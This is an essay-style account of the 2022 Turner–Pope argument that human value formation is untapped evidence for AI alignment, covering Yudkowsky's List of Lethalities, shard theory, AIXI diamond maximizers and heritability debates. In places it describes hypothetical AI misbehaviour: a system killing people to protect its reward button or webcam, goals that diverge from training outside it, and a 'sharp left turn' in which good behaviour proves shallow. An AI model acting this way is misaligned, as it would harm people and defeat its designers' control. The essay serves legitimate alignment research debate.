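# Turner and Pope's claim that humans are untapped evidence about alignment

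## The 2022 post and the dispute it came from

"Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" is an essay about how to do AI safety research. Alex Turner published it on 14 July 2022 on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers and amateurs argue about the risks of advanced AI. Turner wrote the text but credits a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, with the habit of mind behind it, which is to ask how humans manage whichever part of the alignment problem looks hard. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) describes how Turner later worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and resigned over military work.

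Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Designers cannot type those goals in, because they train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. The system produces an answer or an action, a formula scores it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. A formula that measures error is called a loss function, and training reduces that error. Reward is a signal during learning that strengthens the behaviour or thinking that led to it. Pleasure works similarly in people, as when the pleasure of a sweet taste makes a child more likely to repeat whatever led to the sweet.

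Turner and Pope are most interested in value formation, the process by which a learner comes to care about particular things within one lifetime or training run. In their account, shard theory, past reward builds up many separate influences on a person's decisions, called shards, rather than a single master goal. Particular situations trigger these shards. A child who has enjoyed lollipops comes to feel a strong pull towards them at a sweetshop counter but not in the bath. On this view, the child's values are roughly a large collection of such pulls.

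### Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

In June 2022 shard theory was still a draft that a few people had read. On 5 June, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent about two decades on the problem. People in the field often call the post the List.

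Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with an AGI that could do some enormously useful piece of engineering with less than an even chance of killing a billion people. *AGI Ruin* does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks ordinary science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody alive to try again.

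Of the 43 points, items 16, 19 and 21 matter most for the dispute with Turner and Pope. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that heavy optimisation on a simple objective need not produce a mind that pursues that objective. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of an organism's genes through itself and its relatives. That exact and fairly simple criterion shaped our ancestors for a very long time, yet people do not pursue it. They want food, sex, friends and children, and they took up contraception once they had the technology. Yudkowsky stresses that this is what happened in "the only case we know about". If he is right, finding a good loss function and training hard on it is not enough to ensure that the resulting mind wants what the loss function measures.

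Evolution is only one case, but Yudkowsky adds that there seem to be "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same again, which item 21 sketches. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and training can correct those errors. But a goal can agree with the loss function on every case in training and differ from it elsewhere, which leaves training no error to correct. Abilities should therefore carry over to new situations better than good intentions do. This argument is about what kind of feedback exists, so it would keep some force even if the comparison with evolution turned out to be a poor one.

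In item 19, Yudkowsky says there is no known way to use loss functions or rewards to point a mind at particular things in the environment, as opposed to shallow functions of its own data. Training works on a system's sensory inputs and reward, but designers want the system to care about things in the world beyond those inputs, such as the people in front of a camera. The List uses the example of a webcam. Nobody knows a test on the webcam's picture that would guarantee the world is safe for the creatures outside the webcam. A powerful system that cared about the picture or the reward could do very well by getting rid of everyone who might interfere with the camera or the reward button.

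Yudkowsky allows in the same item that humans are an exception, since they did end up with motives that point at least partly to their environment. He counts this as something that can happen by accident. Item 19 is about what engineers knew how to do on purpose in 2022, so the existence of people who love their families does not by itself refute it. A critic has to show that the human case contains at least the beginnings of a method.

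### The quarrel in the comments

Turner tried to do that in a comment under the List, which began by saying that reading the List had been a relief because it contained no new kind of obstacle. Turner then asked about the aiming problem. If it is so hard to get an intelligence to care about the real world, "how does the genome do it millions of times each day?" People reliably form values about the world as they understand it, so some mechanism must produce those values. Turner added that the genome probably does this with loss functions and fairly crude reward signals, the tools that Yudkowsky had dismissed for this purpose.

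Another commenter agreed that people care about things outside their own heads, and that one can predict fairly well what kinds of things these will be. But the commenter argued that alignment involves a designer who chooses a target and needs the system to care about it, whereas no one chose what humans love. If evolution counts as the designer, it failed, because people do not care about genetic fitness. Turner agreed that evolution had failed in this strict sense, and restated the requirement for alignment: the route from training to values must be steerable as well as predictable, so that a designer could direct it toward rocks, cheese wheels, or cooperation with humans. The commenter said that sounded right.

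I think this small exchange settles more than most of the longer ones.

That agreement narrows the dispute considerably. Yudkowsky's statement still accurately describes what engineers could do in 2022, since nobody in the thread produced a way to choose the target. But if Turner is right about the brain, crude signals can tie a mind's values to the outside world, and engineers just don't know how they do it.

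Pope also commented under the List, and disagreed with it on broader grounds. He wrote that human values are sturdier than they feel from the inside, and that the process that forms them is not exotic. He also argued that an AI that shared only some of those values might still leave humanity in a tolerable state, however capable it became. In June 2022, both Pope and Turner were claiming much more than they had shown. Pope admitted that readers could not properly judge his claims without a framework he had yet to write up, and Turner guessed that the draft on shard theory had made sense to perhaps ten people.

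Turner came back to the List in January 2023 with a point-by-point reply. On evolution, Turner answered that the reward circuitry of a single human brain is a closer match to AI training than natural selection is. On aiming, Turner answered that Yudkowsky misunderstands what reward does. In Turner's view, reward shapes a system's thinking during training, but the system need not adopt reward as its goal. Turner granted that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably learn values compatible with ours. But nobody knows how to make one reliably care about its camera feed or its reward either, and Turner saw no reason to treat those as its default goals. This argument removes a default that Yudkowsky had relied on, but it does not supply a method for instilling compatible values.

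The tone had sharpened by the time Turner wrote a later review of the List. He advised new researchers not to spend much effort absorbing it, and suspected that Yudkowsky had fixed his assumptions before deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had once thought disaster much less likely, so he too had changed his mind on the evidence, but in the opposite direction from Turner.

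### What Turner argued in July 2022

The main text of the July essay argues against an article on the website Arbital about the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Turner objects that the article jumps from this simplified goal to technical questions about an idealised agent, when people who care about diamonds already exist and nobody has asked how they came to care. Yudkowsky is the target in both disputes, which may be why readers mistake the essay for a rebuttal of the List.

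Turner responds to the evolution argument in a footnote, supposing for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky is right and that rerunning evolution would produce minds with very different values. Turner says this would hardly matter, because nobody is going to build AGI that way, and promises fuller reasons later.

The essay argues at length that researchers who want to create a mind with chosen values should study the minds that already have values, and return to them whenever they learn something new about learning. Some people value diamonds, friends, or the welfare of animals, and the essay reasons that real processes in their brains during their lifetimes must have caused them to. Turner allows that human value formation may be too complicated to be useful, and that people may have special built-in features without which they would develop quite different values. "But if that were true,"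 Turner asks, "wouldn't that be important to know?"

Turner wants to understand alignment well enough to choose the outcome. With that understanding, a researcher could build an AI that makes diamonds, then change the process a little and get one that presses green buttons forever. Turner does not conclude in the essay that alignment will be easy because it works in people. He says he does not want to extrapolate from "the human datapoint", for example by reasoning that things go well between dogs and people, so perhaps they will go well with slightly superhuman machines.

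After an argument with one reader, Turner added a note to the essay that narrows the claim further. He concedes that there may be valid reasons to work on the technical problem in the Arbital article, and says the essay was not meant as a general case against doing so. His objection was that the article as written gave too little evidence for working on that problem.

Turner and Pope argue mostly outside the essay for the bolder thesis that crude reward plus ordinary learning is enough to yield human values. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast interview, Pope (2023) writes that human value formation is "not that complex" and that researchers might guide a similar process in AI. He estimates the chance of doom at around 5 percent, whereas Yudkowsky would count anything short of near-certain extinction as a success.

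The July essay does contain traces of this thesis. In one passage, an imaginary alien recalls having produced humans with fairly crude reward signals, and Turner explains in a footnote that the alien expresses his own beliefs at the time about how human values form. He also expects the first AGI to acquire its values through a process much more like a human lifetime than like anything in the theory of idealised agents. He states these as beliefs and leaves the arguments for them to later posts.

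A critic can reject shard theory without rejecting the advice to study people. If kindness turned out to depend on elaborate inborn machinery in the brain, and simple rewards could never have produced it, shard theory would be in serious trouble. The advice would hold up well, since studying people is how anyone would have found this out. Someone can also accept the advice in full and still think, with Yudkowsky, that the first attempt to align a powerful AI will fail.

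### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, selecting it for wider attention. The curation notice's writer was not sure about all the examples but thought the general principles were sound. The LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released a recording on 8 August, and the post drew about 94 comments. Some readers said it had given them a new way to think about alignment. Another still could not identify the central point after two readings and asked for it in a hundred words or fewer.

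The dispute over the List has lasted longer. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, were still arguing over how Yudkowsky's forecasting record compares with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher and a longtime critic of Yudkowsky. One commenter put Christiano slightly ahead. In August 2026, another LessWrong post discussed Turner's departure from Google DeepMind and his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

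## The argument that research should start from humans

Turner's essay works through examples and never lists its premises. In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A research direction deserves attention only if some evidence singles it out from the many alternatives.
2. Proposals for making AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, want diamonds do not have enough evidence of that kind behind them.
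3. Some minds that already exist care about real objects, such as diamonds, dogs and friends.
4. Everything that exists has a causal explanation, so there is a true account of how those minds came to care.
5. The first AGI will probably form its values more as people do than as AIXI would.
6. Alignment researchers should therefore study people first.

The conclusion also depends on something missing from the list, which is that researchers can find the explanation and do something with it.

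### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows if run on an impossibly large computer. The goal is simple to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to formalize love or fairness. Yudkowsky points out that if the problem is still very hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the only thing that makes alignment difficult.

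Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* approaches the task through AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that might describe how its actions lead to what it senses and the reward it gets. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs lose weight as they predict badly. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward. A limited version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

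To make AIXI-tl pursue diamonds instead of reward, a designer would have to find where those programs represent diamonds. If the agent has a webcam, a program that predicts the webcam's picture well probably contains some model of the room, but that model could be in any format, and the designer knows only what the program's final output means. Rewarding pictures of diamonds would run into the List's webcam problem, since the agent could fake the pictures. Ontology identification is the problem of finding a concept such as "diamond" inside an agent's own model of the world, even after that model changes.

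The article also considers an agent whose hypotheses all share one readable format. This agent, AIXI-atomic, can only conceive of universes made of classical atoms, so a short routine can count the diamonds in each one. Once experiments revealed that real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, the simplest hypothesis still open to AIXI-atomic would be that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

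Turner picks out three of the article's ideas for further research. One is to search AIXI-tl's programs for whatever represents diamonds. Another is to restrict AIXI-tl to hypotheses in a more readable language, perhaps one that describes causes and effects, so that a designer could point to the cause of a diamond picture. The last is to work out in theory how an agent could have a model with at least two levels and switch between them, as an engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry.

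### Whether AIXI deserved the attention

Turner thinks these ideas are reasonable given their starting point, but he objects to the starting point. He compares them to a friend's suggestion, after you lose your phone, that you look at an exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but the friend has given no reason to look there first.

The principle that most of the evidence goes into deciding which possibilities to consider is Yudkowsky's own. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, a detective with no clues in a town of a million people proposes that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass. The detective has not accused Snodgrass, but has already skipped most of the work of finding the culprit. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If each clue halves the number of possibilities, it takes 27 clues to narrow them to about ten boxes, and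 only four more to have better than even odds of choosing the right one.

Chris Leong, a commenter on the essay, strongly disagreed with Turner's use of this principle. He argued that studying AIXI-tl was not absurd, because a technique that kept it valuing diamonds through a change in its physics might well carry over to other designs. Leong seems right about this. The detective is proposing an answer, whereas a researcher who starts with AIXI is choosing a practice problem. The researcher needs only some reason to think the problem will teach something, which takes much less than 27 bits of evidence.

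Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, agreed with Turner that the brain is worth studying. But he denied that ontology identification and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (a formal model in which a machine learns a person's preferences by working with them) deserved less consideration. He thought both arise naturally as subproblems from good lines of reasoning. Like Leong, he saw AIXI as a legitimate first way to make a vague problem concrete.

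Yudkowsky makes the fullest case for this way of working in *Unbounded analysis*, using the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, given an unrealistic amount of computing power. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what kind of work a chess machine had to do. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. He admits that such analyses can simplify away the confusing part, and that errors are harder to catch when nobody can run the code.

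Shannon's idealised program was useful because searching through moves is central to chess. The dispute is over whether AIXI preserves what is central to caring about diamonds. A commenter under the Arbital article thought it doesn't, and called the difficulty an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argued that an agent that has learned from experience what a programmer is can use the same kind of learning again when its model of physics changes. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about the world is a real problem, but found this a strange way to approach it. The commenter also said that people at MIRI, when pressed, had all resorted to a subtler justification that the commenter had not seen in print.

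That helps Turner only with the narrow version of his claim. In a note added after talking with Gao, he mentions other reasons he finds ontology identification unattractive, but he does not argue for them in the essay. The case against AIXI therefore rests on a gap in one article's reasoning. The essay still supports studying people, but it gives little reason to study them first.

Turner also gives an example of making the mistake himself. In 2018 he was thinking about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* sets the goal of building an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished and possibly containing errors. Turner's idea was that the AI should simulate many ways its designers could have got it wrong, and avoid plans that usually turn out badly in those simulations. For example, an AI assistant that was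 sure its boss wanted a computer wiped would test its reasoning on a range of imaginary bosses. If it was usually wrong about them, it would leave the computer alone.

In the essay, Turner says that he was trying out clever ideas when he should have been looking for the human mechanism. Yet the 2018 idea did draw on people. His write-up began with a ruler who sincerely believes that taking total power would help everyone, but holds back, knowing how badly such reasoning has gone in the past. Turner had thought about how a sensible person ought to reason, but had not asked what happens in the brains of people who do reason that way. The advice to "look at humans" is vague unless it means studying what happens in their brains.

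Formal work on corrigibility has also produced some results. MIRI proposed the research problem in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, paraphrases a lost passage in which MIRI attributed its strong confidence that the problem is hard to intuitions it gained while trying to solve it. Turner could fairly reply that intuitions from a toy problem are only as good as the toy problem itself. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, is harder for him to dismiss. It gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without sacrificing performance, and the method does not come from studying people.

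### People who care about diamonds and dogs

The commenter Rudi C doubted that anyone values diamonds for their own sake. He knew of nobody who cared about them as a chemical structure, and attributed demand to deceptive marketing and monopoly. If so, people want diamond rings because sellers manipulated them into wanting a symbol of wealth, and that manipulation is a poor model for alignment.

Turner can drop the diamond example, since the essay also mentions dogs and friends, and one of its footnotes calls diamond's crisp definition a red herring. But Yudkowsky chose diamond so that anyone could say exactly what the agent was supposed to want, and nobody can define a friend that precisely. Even a devoted collector wants only some diamonds, and wants other things too. People show that a mind can care about real objects, but since no person is a maximizer, they don't show that anyone could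 build one.

Another reader asked whether people's values attach to real dogs or only to their ideas of dogs. A dog's owner might be given two buttons. One makes the dog sad but leaves the owner believing it is happy, and the other does the reverse. An owner who loves the dog presses the second. The reader objected that the owner is still only choosing among present estimates of what will happen to the dog. That may be right as philosophy, but it matters little to an engineer, because the owner's choice helps the actual dog. An AIXI whose reward came from seeing a happy dog would press the first button.

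Turner developed this comparison in a short post about what he calls general alignment properties. A genome in an embryo and AIXI with a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) both specify an agent. A property is general if it would interest people trying to align many kinds of agent, whatever those agents want. For example, AIXI values only its own observations, while people value things in the world that they observe, such as dogs.

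Turner's main example is a variant of AIXI that he calls latent-diamond-AIXI. It takes its 50 most probable hypotheses about the world, scans each one for atomic representations of diamond, and prefers actions that lead to more diamond. If hypothesis *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and contains *D*ᵢ diamonds after a given action, that action scores *p*₁*D*₁ + *p*₂*D*₂ + … + *p*₅₀*D*₅₀. If the agent learns enough physics that none of its top 50 hypotheses describes the world in terms of atoms, the scan finds no diamonds and every action scores zero. The agent still predicts the world very well, but it no longer has any reason to make diamonds. Turner points out that physicists do not stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics.

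One commenter thought this comparison unfair. Sugar still tastes sweet to someone who has learned chemistry, because the tongue does not change, and the commenter asked why the agent could not be given a diamond detector. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) had already noted that an agent can avoid the problem by valuing only its perceptions, as AIXI does, and that people and other animals partly rely on something similar. Turner answered that AIXI lacks the mechanism by which reward builds learned values in people. Hutter's "reward" is just a score for sequences of observations, so a detector alone would bring back the webcam problem.

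People do not always cope well with a new picture of the world, though. The Arbital article discusses people who hear that reality is only atoms and feel that love and meaning have no place in it. Their desires respond to people as the brain normally represents them, not to a cloud of atoms. The article also asks how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees share many of ours. Two people can accept the same neuroscience, still care about persons, and disagree about whether a chimpanzee is one. So Turner is right that human values usually survive such changes, but a designer would also need to know what form those values will take afterwards.

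Turner's post lists two more properties. One is the ability to reason about oneself as part of the world. People can learn that anger makes them meaner, or that taking cocaine now will make them more likely to take it later, but AIXI cannot reason properly about itself in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same contrast between AIXI, which suits an agent outside its environment, and an agent made of the same pieces as everything around it. The other property is how far apart two agents' values end up when their designs differ slightly at the start. Turner calls this important but does not say how well people do on it.

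### An explanation that exists and one that researchers can use

One of the essay's arguments is a thought experiment in which an alien says that its people solved alignment some time ago. They built and trained "protein computers", which are human beings, and some ended up with your values. The alien has forgotten how the method worked and cannot promise that it scales to greater intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the computers for anyone to study. Turner thinks that many alignment researchers would then have to make studying them their top priority. In a footnote, he concedes that the aliens aligned some of the computers on purpose and evolution did not, but he considers this irrelevant because his point is that the computers exist.

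Turner stresses asking "questions with guaranteed answers", such as how people come to love dogs. The question of how to make AIXI love diamonds may have no answer. Ege Erdil, the reader who had asked for the point in a hundred words, replied that the essay's title was like calling nuclear forces an untapped wealth of energy, which is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to extract it. Another reader answered that physicists had at least tried hard to extract nuclear energy, while almost nobody had made a serious effort to study how human values form.

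Erdil's objection separates three claims that the alien story combines: that an explanation exists, that researchers can find it, and that it would help them build safe AI. The first is almost certain, but it gives little reason to believe the other two, just as knowing that the lost phone must be somewhere gives little reason to think it can be found.

One commenter questioned whether researchers can find the explanation, having never seen a truly mechanistic, step-by-step account of how anything works in human psychology. Turner's answer is mostly patience. We may have little time to study human-level AI before it surpasses us, but we have plenty of time to study humans, and he wants researchers to return to them after every major insight into learning. If human values do prove too tangled, he adds, it might be better to design simpler agents and study those, which is fairly close to what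 Yudkowsky was doing. Researchers may also disagree about where to look. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference paper, also draws lessons for AI from people, but it treats getting self-interested people to act well towards others as a problem that societies have to solve, and a complete account of one person's brain could miss much of how they do it.

In the argument over usefulness, the reader who answered Erdil also said that people studied birds to make planes, even though planes do not fly like birds. Erdil disputed that this had helped the Wright brothers. A Wikipedia passage posted in the thread gives some support to each side. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and the brothers decided that a flying machine should bank into turns in the same way. But Wilbur got the idea for how to build this from idly twisting a long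 cardboard box in the bicycle shop.

Pope used birds to answer a different objection, that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and treat animals much worse. He pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight led to machines that can. He argued that until someone understands why some people care about animals, nobody can say that the same process would fail in an AI. Turner replied similarly to a reader who dismissed empathy in AI because evolution would not act on it, saying that by that reasoning planes could not fly either. Both replies answer people who are sure that the human case is useless, but neither shows that it is useful. The engineers who built heavy aircraft had a theory of lift that worked at any size, and nobody has a comparable theory of values.

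Turner expects the first AGI to form values more as people do than as AIXI would, which is meant to fill some of that gap. The claim is fairly safe, since no company trains a model by weighing every possible program. But AIXI is such a distant point of reference that a neural network could be much more like a child than like AIXI and still be very unlike a child.

Gao also worried that a method that usually produces decent people might fail in a much more capable system, and safety work has to plan for the worst case. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a partial answer. Carlsmith agrees that strange or even slightly flawed motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks researchers don't need to build such an AI, especially at the intermediate levels of ability where AI could help with safety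 research. If Carlsmith is right, evidence from ordinary, imperfect people could be useful for those intermediate systems even if it is of little use for a superintelligence.

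## How people come to value things, and what evolution shows

Turner stated the factual core of his case in June 2022, in the comments under the List, where he told one reader to forget about rerunning evolution and look at what happens afterwards. Evolution produced the human genome, which specifies a brain that learns most of its knowledge and values over a lifetime. These brains reliably come to care about certain kinds of real things, such as dogs, so some process between the genome and the adult must reliably produce values about real things.

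Turner's favourite case is a child who grows up with a dog. The child will very probably come to value the dog for its own sake, not only for the pleasant feelings it brings. This would happen even though the child's genes don't describe that particular dog and nobody operates on the child's brain to instil the value.

AI designers need to produce a mind that values the particular kind of thing they have chosen. Turner considers this harder than producing a mind that values its own sensations, or one that reliably values something beyond its senses when nobody can predict whether that will be dogs or tree branches. Turner thinks the genome manages even the harder task, because children who grow up with a dog so often come to love it. But the genome supplies only the learning process, while the household picks the dog. This difference might not matter to someone training an AI, who controls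 both the process and the upbringing.

A commenter replied that everyone, including Yudkowsky, already agreed that such minds are possible. The commenter thought the human case made them look only slightly easier to build, which was the question that mattered. Values that don't correspond to a simple sensation would be better evidence. Many people's wish not to live in a perfect simulation is one such value, because no bodily pleasure trains it, whereas orgasm directly rewards an interest in sex.

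Turner thought three ingredients were enough to explain how people come to value things: crude hard-wired reward circuitry, reinforcement learning, and self-supervised prediction, in which a learner guesses what it will sense next and corrects itself without a teacher. A toddler's brain that keeps predicting what happens at home will form a concept of the dog, because the dog explains so much of what happens there. Stroking the dog sets off reward circuits that respond only to things like warmth and touch. Reinforcement then strengthens the thinking that led the toddler to stroke the dog, which involved the concept of the dog. After enough repetitions, the thought of the dog is itself a reason to get up and look for it. This account more easily explains why a child seeks out the dog than why the child grieves when it dies.

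### What the genome cannot point to

Turner thinks the inborn part is simple mainly because of information inaccessibility, the genome's inability to refer directly to concepts that a brain has yet to learn. He made this argument in a post a week before the July essay. Engineers who want a trained network to value trees cannot know in advance where the network will represent trees, and the designers of a diamond maximizer face the same problem. Likewise, the genome cannot wire up a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, because that idea will not form at a predictable place in the brain.

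The senses are different because the genome can specify where nerve cells in the retina are. Turner therefore accepts that people may have a built-in detector for cute faces, but he doubts that they have one for thoughts about cheating on a partner or for the belief that someone else has higher status.

One workaround Turner considered is that the concept of a person might always form in the same position relative to the visual areas, so an inborn circuit could detect it there. But people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would miss the concept and they would lose whatever concern for others it was supposed to ensure. Turner concluded that such a circuit either does not exist or is not an important cause of concern for others. He first put the chance of some other workaround below 4 percent. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher,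 he raised his estimate of the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events to about 8 percent, and later cut it to 3 percent.

According to Turner, at least one of these must be true:

- The genome has solved the problem, and AI designers could solve it too.
- The genome has solved it in a way that AI designers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot refer directly to most of the concepts that matter to people.

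Turner believes that the genome cannot locate concepts such as dogs and friends. If he is right, people come to love dogs and friends without their genes locating those concepts, and an AI's designers might not have to locate them either. He would also have welcomed evidence that the genome can locate them, because designers could copy its solution.

Several readers thought an inborn circuit could work using only a rough stand-in for a concept. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is normally its parent, and is already attached by the time it can recognise the parent. It may follow a person or a glider if one is there instead. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and deep learning, argued that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy start from similar stand-ins. Turner answered that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so the genome doesn't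 have to locate a learned concept. He asked another reader what could possibly serve as a stand-in for an idea like "someone is cheating me".

Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, objected that evolution had built elaborate systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating long before the cortex existed. In his view, the newer parts of the brain learn to predict the signals from these older systems, so thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old chemistry of fear, although no gene describes the man. Turner conceded that his post should have discussed this mechanism but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas.

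Turner's negative point holds up fairly well, because a gene cannot specify the location of an idea that nobody has had yet. But the argument is much weaker support for the claim that the reward system is crude, since the genome could work indirectly and still need a long list of stand-ins, each appearing at the right age. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind and whose picture of the brain shard theory largely adopts, would not have called the reward system crude. He guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

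Evolution has also had a long time to adjust those lines. One commenter, GeneSmith, asked how badly a designer could get the settings wrong and still end up with an agent that broadly shares human values. Turner accepts that evolution made some adjustments. He says it "absolutely can and did" favour genomes that grow into minds that care more about their own group, and denies only that it did so by wiring up a circuit for that idea. This does not answer the objection, because someone who copied Turner's three ingredients without the adjustments might get a mind that values real things but treats people badly. Turner did not claim otherwise, and said he was not arguing that more than 95 percent of people form values we would want in an AGI.

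### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a different criticism of shard theory in October 2022. He called it a blank slate theory, in which people are born with a few pleasures and the rest comes from experience. He argued against it using evidence from behaviour genetics, which compares twins, adopted children and other relatives to estimate how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences.

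Miller cited a 2015 analysis that pooled 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. He put the heritability of political values and of the main personality traits at about 40 percent each, and listed studies that found some genetic influence on religiosity, vegetarianism, sexual jealousy and attitudes to dishonesty. In other animals, 476 estimates of the heritability of behaviour averaged 0.24.

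Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences. In the simplest case, where genes and environment act independently, it equals *V*(genes) divided by *V*(genes) + *V*(environment), where *V* is the variation each one causes. A heritability of 0.4 for political values means that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation among the people in the study, in the conditions they lived in, not that genes fix 40 percent of each person's politics. The figure can be misleading. Genes build legs, but the number of legs a person has is low in heritability because accidents and illness cause most of the variation.

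Turner answered objections like Miller's with the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable even though our ancestors had little use for it and a gene cannot refer to algebra. He suggested that genes might affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect, and he expected something similar for inherited biases. Pope was surprised that anyone took shard theory for a blank slate theory, since he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values. In his view, the theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much.

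Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. He thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall as people accumulated experience on top of their inborn rewards. Byrnes found the rise unsurprising. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child she never hears such ideas, but as an adult she meets many people and arguments, and the authoritarian ones appeal to her. Her genes therefore influence her politics more once she has encountered a wider range of views.

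High heritability rules out the theory that upbringing alone makes people's values differ. But it doesn't distinguish a gene that encodes a value from a gene that leads to the value by making some experience more pleasant. Heritability also measures only differences between people, so it is little evidence about what nearly everyone shares. Turner's argument is mostly about what people share, such as the ability to care about a dog at all.

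Miller's deeper objection was that if a genome cannot encode a fear of death because it cannot read the finished brain, it could not encode a spine or a retina either. A commenter replied that Miller was treating a claim about development as a claim about evolution. A baby is born with a blink reflex, but not with an abstract fear of death or a desire for dollar bills. Natural selection can favour many results, but Turner and Pope want to know the steps by which a growing brain reaches them. Miller answered that these steps are usually too complicated for people to follow, even for a finger, and that failing to imagine them proves nothing. He found it more useful to ask what problem a behaviour solves. Some jumping spiders have eyes that can see predators behind them, and Miller counted this as a fear of death built into the body. That account may be enough for a biologist, but an engineer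 who wants to produce a similar fear by training still needs to know the steps.

### Evolution, lifetimes and training runs

Everyone in this dispute wants to predict how training will shape an AI's values, but they disagree about which precedent to use. Yudkowsky starts from evolution and the values it gave people, while Turner and Pope start from one person's reward circuitry and the values that person develops.

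| | Evolution | One human lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common genes are in a population | Connections in one brain | Numbers in one network |
| What drives the change | Who leaves descendants | Prediction errors and reward | Prediction errors and reward |
| How often | Once a generation | Continually | After each batch of data |

The reader who argued with Turner under the List compared AI engineers to evolution. Engineers choose a general design and then run gradient descent, the usual automatic training procedure. The reader compared the network's numbers to DNA. Turner objected that the genome doesn't set the connections in an adult brain. It sets up a learner, as engineers do, and experience determines the rest.

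An earlier post by Byrnes, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, uses an AI that learns to play Pac-Man to separate the two levels. The inner algorithm takes the screen as input and outputs moves, while the outer algorithm edits the inner one until it plays well. In human evolution, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. But the brain also learns, so the human case has a level that the Pac-Man case lacks.

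How useful it is to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime depends on how much of a person is learned. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* how the two processes compare, and Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He added that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, thinks learning within a lifetime matters less, and that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares seemed closer to that school. This difference explains some of the misunderstanding in the debate. If the genome determines most of our values, there is little lifetime learning to compare with AI training, and evolution becomes the natural precedent.

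Turner admits that brains are not artificial networks, but he argues that nearly every difference between the two is even larger between evolution and artificial networks. He also says that people do not simply pursue reward, so their values are a failure to adopt the goal of their own reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. But Yudkowsky could take that as more evidence that training does not produce what it rewards. Turner replies that nobody should want an AI to pursue reward.

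*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, gives the best short defence of Yudkowsky's choice of evolution. The pessimist returns to evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. Evolution has already prepared a child's brain for learning, so childhood cannot show what happens when a blind search first produces such a mind.

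### The sharp left turn

Soares expects AI to go through what he calls a sharp left turn, in which its abilities leap forward in many areas at once and whatever had kept it well behaved turns out to be shallow. He uses the same precedent as item 16 of the List, that people became able to reason about genetic fitness and still did not pursue it.

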